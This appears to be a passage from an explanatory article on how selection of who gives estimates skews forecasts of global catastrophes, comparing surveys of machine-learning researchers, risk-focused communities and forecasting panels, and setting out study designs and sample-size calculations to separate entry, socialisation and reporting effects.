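# Study designs that counter estimator selection in catastrophe forecasting

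## What is estimator selection, and what would a study have to do to remove it?

Estimator selection is the tendency for the people who estimate a risk to have started with different beliefs from the whole group of people competent to estimate it. It can affect estimates of any risk, but it matters most for global catastrophes such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over advanced AI. These events have few or no precedents, so forecasters cannot count past cases as an insurer counts house fires. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources that dealt with the likelihood of such hazards. Of these, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, a data set or a formal argument.

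Averaging many opinions helps when people err in different directions, because the errors cancel, but it helps much less when they err in the same direction. Beard and colleagues point out that large groups often share biases, and that a close-knit community can reinforce them. If 500 people took up a subject for the same reason, their average will be about as biased as the average of 50 such people.

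### Three routes to a skewed pool

People's beliefs about a field affect whether they enter it, which is the entry route to estimator selection. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by the research group AI Impacts, applies this idea to predictions of when AI will match human abilities. It argues that optimists about AI progress are more likely to become AI researchers, and that the most optimistic of them go on to specialise in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth. In the predictions the group examined, the median AGI specialist expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI.

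Entry can also happen in stages. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the economist Philip Trammell's account of this. Someone hears a first round of arguments for an unusual claim and drops the subject if unpersuaded. Those who stay raise their objections and hear a second round, and so on. After several rounds, most of the people who know the deepest arguments believe the claim, because only people persuaded by the earlier ones heard them. Doubters leave at different rounds, so each doubter's reason for leaving looks wrong to nearly everyone who stayed.

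Belonging to a community can also change a person's estimate (the socialisation effect). The pseudonymous blogger titotal gives a hypothetical example in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A prominent thinker puts the risk from some new hazard at 5%, colleagues asked later have that number in mind, and 5% soon becomes the moderate position, which newcomers adopt out of deference. If the first figure had been 0.1%, the community might have settled on that instead.

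Finally, some people who hold an estimate publish it or answer surveys, and others do not. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and who expect human-level AI in ten different decades of this century. Only those who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention it, so a reader who collects predictions from the ten books finds only early dates. In a milder form of this reporting selection, people answer but shift their estimate towards what their audience expects.

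Selection could have occurred by all three routes in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026. Organisers asked people attending a small conference, the Summit on Existential Security, for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%. The conference was for people who already work on such risks, and one critic guessed that the circle it drew on accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about them. Attendees could read memos by prominent colleagues before answering, though according to the write-up many had probably answered first. The published figures cover only the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. The write-up includes a warning that the sample probably leans towards people who had already concluded that the risks deserve dedicated attention.

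### A field of 1,000 people

An example with invented numbers shows why such a survey is hard to interpret. Suppose a field has 1,000 people, of whom 900 put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and 100 put it at 20%. The field's mean is (900 × 1% + 100 × 20%) / 1,000, or 2.9%. A community then forms around the risk, and 9 of the 900 people in the low group join, along with 30 of the 100 in the high group. The mean among these 39 members is (9 × 1% + 30 × 20%) / 39, or 15.6%. A survey of the community therefore gives a mean more than five times the field's, even though nobody has changed their mind or misreported anything.

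In a different history, 39 people join for reasons unrelated to the risk, perhaps because the community has jobs to offer. A random draw from the field would bring in about 35 people at 1% and 4 at 20%, so the members start with a mean of 2.9%. After a few years among their new colleagues, 26 of the 35 have moved from 1% to 20%, so the community again has 9 members at 1% and 30 at 20%.

A survey at that point returns the same 39 answers as before. Because the two data sets are identical, no statistical analysis can show which history produced them. Reporting could also produce the same answers, if all 1,000 people were sent a questionnaire and only 9 of the low group and 30 of the high group replied.

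Surveying outsiders does little to show whether entry or socialisation produced the skew. The 961 people outside the community would average 2.4% if entry produced it and 2.9% if socialisation did. Both figures are far below the insiders' 15.6%, so the survey would find a wide gap either way. Recording each member's estimate on the day they joined would distinguish the two explanations, because those estimates would average 15.6% if entry was responsible and 2.9% if socialisation was. To detect reporting selection, a researcher would have to get answers from a sample of the people who did not reply.

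Even a record from the first day leaves a problem, which Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved for social networks in general in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. Friends behave alike either because one influences the other or because similar people become friends. Suppose an unmeasured trait affects both whom people befriend and how they later behave. A friend's past behaviour is then evidence of the friend's trait, which the other person probably shares because the two are friends, and which affects how that person later behaves. So the friend's past behaviour predicts the other person's future behaviour even if neither influences the other. Controlling for the other person's own past behaviour does not remove the problem.

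For risk estimates, the unmeasured trait might be a taste for long speculative arguments. People with that taste may be more likely to join a risk community and also more likely to raise their estimates over the following years, with or without colleagues' influence. Comparing their estimates before and after joining would make the rise look like an effect of socialisation. To rule this out, a researcher must measure the trait or randomly assign exposure to the community.

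In *Academic discipline and risk perception of technologies*, Weisenfeld and Ott (2011) tried to separate the routes on real data by asking 1,355 students at three north German universities to rate the risks of four technologies. First-term engineering students rated the risks of nanotechnology 0.35 standard deviations below the sample average, and first-term cultural studies students rated them 0.23 above it. These students had barely begun their courses, so the gap probably reflects who entered each field more than what the courses taught.

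To test for socialisation, Weisenfeld and Ott compared beginners with advanced students, expecting the disciplines to differ more among the advanced students. Advanced engineering students did score lower than beginners, at −0.66. But advanced cultural studies students, who were expected to be more worried than beginners, scored −0.06 on information technology, compared with 0.41 for beginners. Weisenfeld and Ott concluded that self-selection mattered more and socialisation played only a minor role. That conclusion is weaker than their finding about beginners, because the two groups were different people, and students who felt out of place may have left before reaching the advanced stage. They call for a study that follows individuals over time.

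### Which way the skew runs, and who is right

When people who find a risk too remote to be worth their time don't give estimates, the average estimate rises. In other fields selection lowers the average. In *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication*, the psychologist Sjöberg (1992) considered why nuclear experts rate nuclear risks so much lower than the public does. He suggested that, apart from any effect of knowledge, future experts may first have come to see the risk as small and then chosen the field partly for that reason. He and a colleague had found that Swedish high-school students on the science and technology tracks worried much less about nuclear technology than their classmates did, before any of them had acquired expert knowledge.

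A skewed pool of estimators can still be right. In the field of 1,000 people, the true chance could be 20%, and then the community would consist mostly of the few who recognized this, while the other 900 would be wrong. AI Impacts concede that expertise could explain the two-decade gap between AGI specialists and their colleagues. A commenter replying to Noosphere89 reported becoming more concerned about AI over about four years because of reading critics who, in the commenter's view, missed the main arguments. Noosphere89 agreed that poor criticism of a claim is some evidence for it, but argued that filters like those Trammell describes are strong enough to make that evidence weak.

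Removing estimator selection therefore gives a fair picture of what competent people believe, but it doesn't show whether they are right. AI Impacts notes that bias arises when groups make different numbers of predictions, not from the sorting of people into groups itself. In the data AI Impacts used, AI or AGI researchers made 29 of 41 public statements since 2000.

### Outcomes, odds and scores

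Estimates are comparable only if they concern the same event. *Catastrophe*, unless a study defines it otherwise, means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. Some studies use a much lower threshold, such as the 10 million deaths in the survey behind the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*. *Extinction* means that no humans are left. *Existential catastrophe* means either extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

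That last definition depends on how much one values humanity's prospects. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of enormous future value, which rests on ethical assumptions most people do not hold. The wording also affects answers. One respondent at the February 2026 summit put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another did not count it as disempowerment if humans as they exist today were gone but human preferences still shaped the future.

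A *probability* can describe how often something happens in repeated trials or how strongly a person believes it will happen. Catastrophe estimates mostly describe belief. *Odds* are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. *Log odds* are the natural logarithm of that ratio, which is about −4.6 for 1%, −1.4 for 20% and 0 for 50%. They are useful for comparing small risks because they reflect proportional differences. Going from 1% to 2% raises the log odds by 0.7, about as much as going from 50% to 67%.

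The format of a question can greatly affect people's estimates of very small probabilities. titotal quotes a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 exercise with 169 forecasters (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). In the survey, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. Estimator selection can't explain any of this drop, because both surveys used the same sample.

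The *mean* is the sum of all answers divided by their number, and the *median* is the middle answer. A few very high estimates raise the mean but not the median, which is why the summit's mean was 34% and its median 25%. Analysts often prefer the median for this reason, but it does not protect against entry. The median is 1% in the field of 1,000 people and 20% in the community of 39. It rises twentyfold because the high group has become the majority, while the mean rises about fivefold.

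A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance of happening and says so. The score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not, for an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Saying 1% to look level-headed would raise the expected score to about 0.196, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25. In general, someone who believes *q* and says *p* expects a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. But a forecast of human extinction can't be scored if it comes true, because nobody will be alive to score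 it.

### What each design targets

To remove estimator selection completely, a study would have to choose respondents without regard to their views, get answers from nearly all of them, and do so before they had influenced one another. Existing designs each attempt part of this. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for example, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues selected researchers who had published in leading AI venues, collected answers from 2,778 of them, and tested whether some groups had been more likely to respond than others.

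| Design | Procedure | Route it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling a whole field | Draw respondents from a list compiled without regard to their views on the risk | Entry; also reporting, if researchers check who declined |
| Recording estimates before people join | Ask newcomers for a figure on arrival and again later | Separates entry from socialisation |
| Adding forecasters with good track records | Recruit generalists for past accuracy, whatever their interest in the risk | Entry |
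| Adversarial collaboration | Have concerned experts and sceptics examine their disagreement under agreed rules | Entry and socialisation |
| Rival analysis teams | Give the same evidence to a second team with opposing views | Entry and socialisation |
| Delphi method | Collect anonymous estimates over several rounds, with a summary of the group's answers in between | Socialisation, as pressure to conform within the panel |
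| Blind aggregation | Combine estimates by a rule fixed in advance, without knowing who gave which | Reporting, where an analyst would otherwise choose whose figures count |
| Performance weighting | Give more weight to people who do better on questions with known answers | Entry |
| Payments for honesty on questions that never resolve | Reward people according to how their answers relate to other people's | Reporting, where people shade what they say |
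| Forecasts by AI models | Put the question to a model instead of a panel | Entry and reporting |

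## Do people sampled from a whole field give different estimates from those who study the risk?

Researchers sampled from across machine learning give lower estimates of AI risk than people who work on that risk. In 2023 the median machine-learning author put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In the February 2026 survey of people due to attend a summit on existential risks, the median was 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Some of that gap comes from differences between the questions. The machine-learning figure is also uncertain, because most of the authors surveyed never replied.

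### The surveys of machine-learning authors

A field-wide survey starts from a sampling frame, the list of people from which it draws respondents. The list should be one compiled for another purpose, such as a conference programme, so that people's views on the risk don't affect whether they are on it. Researchers then write to everyone on the list, or to a random sample of them, and reveal as little as they can about the subject. They may also assign respondents at random to different wordings of a question, so that if the groups' answers differ by more than sampling error, the wording is the cause.

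Grace and colleagues have used this design since 2016. Their first two surveys covered authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The second, in 2022, drew 738 replies from a random half of the previous year's authors. For 2023 they added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). They collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%.

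The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Before the main mailing, the team offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered $50 replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The response rate was 15%. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was about 10%.

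All respondents were due to answer a broad question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume such machines would exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

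| Wording in 2023 | Respondents | Mean | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| Long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |

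The answers are close to one another but inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. Mentioning a specific route to disaster probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

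Wording had much larger effects on questions about dates. In the combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation until 2116. Some respondents named the year by which they thought high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving, and others estimated the probability that it would arrive by a set year. The first format produced a date 17 years away and the second a date 34 years away.

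The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9% between those two surveys. Adding new venues had little effect on the results, since the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample held opinions very similar to everyone else's. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results as of October 2025.

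This design removes one kind of entry effect, because authors don't have to care about catastrophe to be on the list. But if optimists about AI progress are more likely to become AI researchers, as the previous section described, even a perfect sample of machine-learning authors would overrepresent them.

### How much non-response could matter

About 85% of the people with working addresses did not reply, and a modest difference in willingness to reply could change the result. If a share *s* of respondents are concerned about the risk, and concerned researchers are *r* times as likely to reply as others, then the concerned share of the whole field is *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)). For example, if 40% of respondents are concerned and concerned researchers are three times as likely to reply, their share of the whole field is 0.4 / (0.4 + 3 × 0.6), or about 18%.

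A ratio of three is a strong assumption. With an overall response rate of 15%, it would mean that about 33% of concerned researchers replied and only 11% of the rest. But a far smaller ratio would overturn the most quoted finding, that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave such an outcome a chance of 5% or more. If researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely to reply as others (response rates of about 17.5% and 12.5%), they would make up only about half of the field.

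In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, Grace argues that such bias is probably small. Among people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the final page, so very few can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. Even if the least concerned 5% had dropped out, and another 5% had skipped the extinction question, the median would still have been 5%. A bigger worry is the 492 people (15% of those who opened the survey) who left without answering anything. They could see only the first three pages of questions, though, and extinction first came up on the third.

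Grace and colleagues also looked at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken part because of a long-standing worry about AI, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. The median was 9% among those who had thought about the subject a lot. Grace and colleagues point out that this difference is hard to interpret, since thinking about a risk may raise people's estimates, but people may also think about it because they are already worried.

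The comparison is good evidence that committed worriers did not create the 5% median, but it doesn't show what sceptics would have said if they had replied. Grace tried to find out in 2024 by giving non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had declined. Only 12 people used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. AI Impacts suggests that people with such motives might make up about 10% of non-respondents, though it thinks even that is unlikely, and says the effect would be small. If all of them would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the share giving 5% or more falls from 58% to 53%, which is still a majority.

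Some of the bias that Grace could measure lowered the estimates of extinction risk. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and gave higher estimates, so a sample with a proportionate number of them would be slightly more worried. Women replied at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the population. A stronger test, which Grace mentions as a possible improvement, would be to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the extra respondents answer differently.

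### Objections to the questions

Several researchers criticised the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them presupposed the existential-risk perspective, and he objected in particular to asking respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. He argued that almost any result could support an alarming conclusion under that assumption.

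The randomised wordings partly answer his objection. Only the broad question about long-run effects contains the assumption, and the three direct questions about extinction produced medians as high or higher. His decision to decline is harder to answer, because it is a documented case of a sceptic dropping out of the sample over the survey's content.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey but regretted it. He complained that the questions mentioned extinction without naming a mechanism and left the imagined AI's abilities and timing unclear. AI Impacts partly concedes this point. Respondents may have been thinking of disempowerment or some other terrible outcome, and some of their comments suggest that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. A headline about a 5% chance of extinction therefore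 overstates what the survey found.

Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the sampling frame for leaving out conferences on AI ethics, such as FAccT and AIES, whose authors might worry more about present harms than about extinction. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore emailed survey invitations, as she had done herself, which would tilt the sample towards junior researchers. Her first objection concerns who counts as a member of the field, and even a 100% response rate would not settle it. An excess of junior respondents should not matter much, because Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

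Other critics objected that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people assumed, and that she had written about the arguments against AI causing extinction. In the FAQ she adds that much of the money raised for the survey went on paying respondents, which reduces non-response bias. None of this rules out an unconscious influence on which questions the team chose to ask. The best protection is for other teams to survey the same field with their own questions.

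### Other samples of AI researchers

Several teams have surveyed whole fields, and their results vary. Grace and colleagues describe a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, who wrote to 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors and received 524 replies. The median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, less than half the figure from the AI Impacts surveys before and after it. They also cite a 2022 survey of computational linguists by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part.

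Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that on the whole they are not. The survey result is compatible with the 5% median, because the London team used an open-ended question about what one thing worried researchers most, and someone can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still name misinformation. Similarly, 86% of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey said that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, which ranked it first of eleven scenarios, while an AI with wrongly set goals came seventh. AI Impacts notes that the London survey had a response rate of 4% and reported no attempt to measure non-response bias.

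*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said the same of faster progress. The difference may reflect a shift in opinion over three years of rapid advances, but it could also come from the different options the surveys offered or a change in who replied. A preference about speed also does not translate into a probability of catastrophe, since a researcher might want a slowdown because of job losses or cybercrime.

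### A standing panel and its conditional forecasts

For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute recruits experts from several fields, including academic computer science, AI companies, economics and AI policy. It also recruits superforecasters (generalists with excellent records on short-run questions) and members of the public. The same people answer new questions in each wave, so the institute can follow how their views change. The range of occupations makes the panel less dependent on any one community. But the experts do not come from a single list, so their average depends on how many the institute recruits from each occupation. Members also have to be willing to keep answering questions about AI, and that willingness might be related to how important they think AI is.

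The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panel members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, using the usual threshold of more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. They gave separate estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

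| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's report on the wave gives no unconditional forecast for an AI catastrophe. A person's unconditional probability would be the average of their conditional ones, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. Someone who accepted both figures for 2100 and gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75% would arrive at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. This is only an illustration, because progress could fall between the two scenarios, and medians from a group do not combine as neatly as one person's beliefs.

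Estimating the risk separately for each scenario helps to locate disagreements. Two people who agree about how dangerous fast AI progress would be may still give very different totals because only one of them expects it. The summit attendees surveyed in February 2026 mostly expected artificial general intelligence soon, with a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of it. Their 25% is therefore most fairly compared with LEAP's 10% for rapid progress. That leaves a gap, but a much smaller one than a comparison with the slow scenario would.

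Which group is more worried depends on how severe the event is. In the panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public. In the XPT, superforecasters had been far less worried than AI experts about extinction. A correction worked out for one question may therefore not carry over to another.

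### What risk-focused communities answered

Three surveys of people with a professional interest in catastrophe produced a wide range of medians. In an informal poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, participants gave a median probability of 5% that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a 2021 survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, of whom 44 replied. The third was the summit survey of February 2026.

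| Group | What they estimated | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction caused by superintelligent AI | 2100 | 5% |
| AI safety researchers, 2021 | A future drastically less valuable than it could have been, because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended | None | 30% |
| Machine-learning authors, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, caused by AI | Next 100 years | 5% |
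| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no cause specified | 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, caused by AI | 2100 | 2% (slow) or 10% (rapid) |

Participants at the 2008 conference gave the same median as machine-learning authors did in all three AI Impacts surveys, so a group that gathers because of an interest in catastrophe does not always give high estimates. The participants were concerned with many hazards, including nanotechnology, pandemics and nuclear war, and may have had no special commitment to AI. They were also asked the narrowest AI question of the three, because disempowerment did not count.

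The 2021 question was much broader. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a further 20% chance that humanity survives but wastes most of its potential should answer 25% to it, but only 5% to a question about extinction. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* noticed that three earlier anonymous surveys, including the 2008 poll, had produced notably lower estimates on somewhat similar questions. The commenter suggested that researchers might disagree about whether small differences in how people set things up could have huge effects on the future's value. A respondent who thinks they could would give a high probability without expecting anyone to die.

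The closest question put to machine-learning authors was about human inability to control AI, which also concerns systems that act against people's wishes. The median answer was 10%, so the gap with the safety researchers is threefold on this question and sixfold on the general one. Some of the remaining gap must come from the broader outcome used in the 2021 survey, but nobody put both questions to the same people, so we don't know how much.

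The summit's question did not specify a cause, while the one for machine-learning authors covered only AI, but a rough correction is possible. In the rapid scenario, the median LEAP expert attributed 67% of the total risk of global catastrophe this century to AI. If that share also applied to the summit's outcome, the 25% estimate would fall to about 17% for AI alone, still more than three times the authors' 5%. The 30% share from the slow scenario would reduce it to 7.5% and close most of the gap. The higher share is more plausible for people who expect general AI by 2033. The difference in deadlines hardly matters, and if anything the authors were asked about a longer period.

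The difference in dates may matter more. The machine-learning researchers answered in 2023, while the attendees had seen more than two further years of AI progress. The researchers' estimate has stayed at 5% since 2016, which suggests that they do not readily change it when AI advances, but we cannot tell from this what they would say in 2026. A clean comparison would ask both groups the same question in the same month. Without one, the surveys support the conclusion that risk-focused people gave higher estimates in 2021 and 2026 than the field did in 2023, probably by a factor of two or three once the questions are made more alike. We cannot tell from the surveys whether those people were already more worried when they started working on the risk.

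### Nuclear war, pandemics and climate

Surveys of whole fields are common outside AI, but the ones that Grace and colleagues cite for comparison don't provide a probability that a pandemic or climate change will kill a tenth of humanity. In 2009 the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science surveyed life scientists about their attitudes to dual-use research, meaning research that could also help somebody to cause harm. The response rate was 15.7%. In the same year Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey of earth scientists about whether the planet had warmed and whether human activity was a significant cause.

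A much-cited 2005 poll on nuclear attack questioned security experts selected by the office of US senator Richard Lugar, who had long worked against the spread of nuclear weapons, rather than a sample of a whole field. On average, the experts gave a 29% chance of a nuclear explosion in an attack somewhere in the world within ten years. A field-wide poll would need a neutral list, such as people who publish in security journals, and that list would miss many of the people in armed forces and governments who know most about how weapons are handled. Participants at the 2008 Oxford conference gave median estimates for extinction by 2100 of 1% from nuclear war and 2% from an engineered pandemic, but they were the kind of risk-focused group that a field-wide sample is supposed to check.

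### The format of the answer

Even a perfect sample would not remove the effect of how a question is asked, which can be larger than the difference between groups. In the Forecasting Research Institute's public survey, described earlier, the median for human extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when respondents saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report a drop of nearly six orders of magnitude for extinction from AI. By comparison, the estimates from the summit and the machine-learning authors differ by a factor of five before any adjustment.

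Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents might show a similar effect to some degree, though training in quantitative work could protect them. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that the effect is large. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole percentage would presumably write 0% or 1%, so an answer of 5% is hard to explain this way. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they were sincere while everyone who answered 5% meant something tiny. As far as Grace knew, the effect had been observed only once. The lower figures are also not necessarily better, because an example such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning may itself pull people towards very small numbers.

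Grace's last argument is weaker. She reasons that if examples of rare events made people sharply lower their estimates, those who had thought most about AI risk would have come across such examples and would give low numbers, but they give somewhat higher ones. Selection could also explain this. People who concluded that the risk was one in a million had little reason to keep thinking about it, so they would be rare among those who have thought about it a lot.

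The surveys of machine-learning authors already randomly assign respondents to different question wordings, so the same method could test this directly. Half the sample would answer in percentages and half in the form "1 in X". Some of the second group would see no examples of rare events, to separate the effect of the format from that of the examples.

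## Did members of risk-focused communities hold high estimates before they joined?

Nobody appears to have published a study that could answer this for any catastrophic risk. Such a study would record estimates from a large group of people before any of them joined a risk-focused community, then track who joined. Organisers of AI safety or biosecurity courses can count how many graduates go on to work in the field, but those counts don't include probability estimates. The nearest evidence on AI comes from surveys of audiences before and after public events, and from one team that surveyed the same researchers again after three years. The best-studied parallel is the long-running debate among economists over whether their students are selfish because selfish people enrol or because the courses make them so.

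### How a cohort study would work

A researcher would start with people not selected for their views on risk, such as everyone beginning a doctorate in computer science or biology at several universities in one year. Each student would estimate the probability of a precisely defined catastrophe. A few years later, the researcher would ask all of them the same question again, including those who had joined a risk-focused community and then left. The researcher would also have to define "joining" in advance, for instance as taking a job or fellowship at an organisation on a fixed list, to avoid choosing whichever definition gave the most striking result.

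The gap between current members and non-members at the end then splits exactly into parts. Let *J* be the average among everyone who joined, *S* the average among joiners who are still members at the end, and *N* the average among people who never joined. All three are averages of the logarithms of people's estimates, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the start and the end of the study. Then

*S*₁ − *N*₁ = (*J*₀ − *N*₀) + [(*J*₁ − *J*₀) − (*N*₁ − *N*₀)] + (*S*₁ − *J*₁)

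Here *J*₀ − *N*₀ is the gap before anyone joined. The expression in square brackets is the joiners' change minus everyone else's. *S*₁ − *J*₁ is the effect of departures, which is positive if the less worried members leave.

Differences between logarithms correspond to ratios, so the final gap can be split into factors that multiply together. Suppose non-members' estimates rise from 1% to 2% because the news has become more alarming. Joiners' estimates rise from 2% to 12%, and those who are still members at the end average 20%. The final gap between members and non-members is then tenfold. Joiners started twice as high as non-members, a factor of 2. Their estimates then rose sixfold while non-members' doubled, a factor of 3. Departures account for the remaining factor of 20/12, or about 1.67, and 2 × 3 × 1.67 is about 10. A researcher who followed only the joiners would attribute the whole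 sixfold rise to the community, although estimates also doubled among people who never joined.

Some of the factor of 3 could still come from an unmeasured trait of the kind Shalizi and Thomas described, rather than from socialisation. An oversubscribed fellowship could address this by assigning places by lottery among qualified applicants and then following both the winners and the losers. The lottery would not show whether the winners had deferred to their new colleagues or learned something true from them.

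### How many people it would take

Few people join such communities, so the study would have to be large. Suppose 500 students take part and 5% of them, or 25 people, later join. People's estimates of small probabilities can differ by factors of hundreds, so assume a standard deviation between individuals of 1.5 orders of magnitude (one order of magnitude is a factor of ten). The joiners' average then has a standard error of 1.5 / √25, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. Including the uncertainty from the other 475 students raises the standard error of the gap between the two groups' averages only to 0.31. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level if the true gap were about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.86 orders of magnitude, which is roughly a factor of seven.

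For AI, risk-focused people seem to give estimates perhaps two or three times as high as the field's when the questions are more alike. A study of 500 students would therefore probably miss the initial gap, even if the whole difference came from who joins. Detecting a threefold gap would take about 1,600 students, and a twofold gap about 4,100.

Changes are easier to detect, because the researcher can compare each person with their own first answer. If first and second answers correlate at 0.8, the standard deviation of the change is about 0.95 orders of magnitude, and 500 students are enough to detect a 3.5-fold community effect. The same study could therefore detect a fourfold effect of socialisation but miss a fourfold effect of entry. A reader who saw a significant result for socialisation and a non-significant one for entry might wrongly conclude that entry did not matter.

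Recruiting from applicants to an introductory course would require fewer people, because a larger share of them go on to join. If 30% joined, 500 applicants would be enough to detect an initial gap of about 2.6-fold. But most applicants have presumably heard some of the arguments and found them worth taking a course on, so this version would miss any selection that happened before they applied.

### Audiences before and after an event

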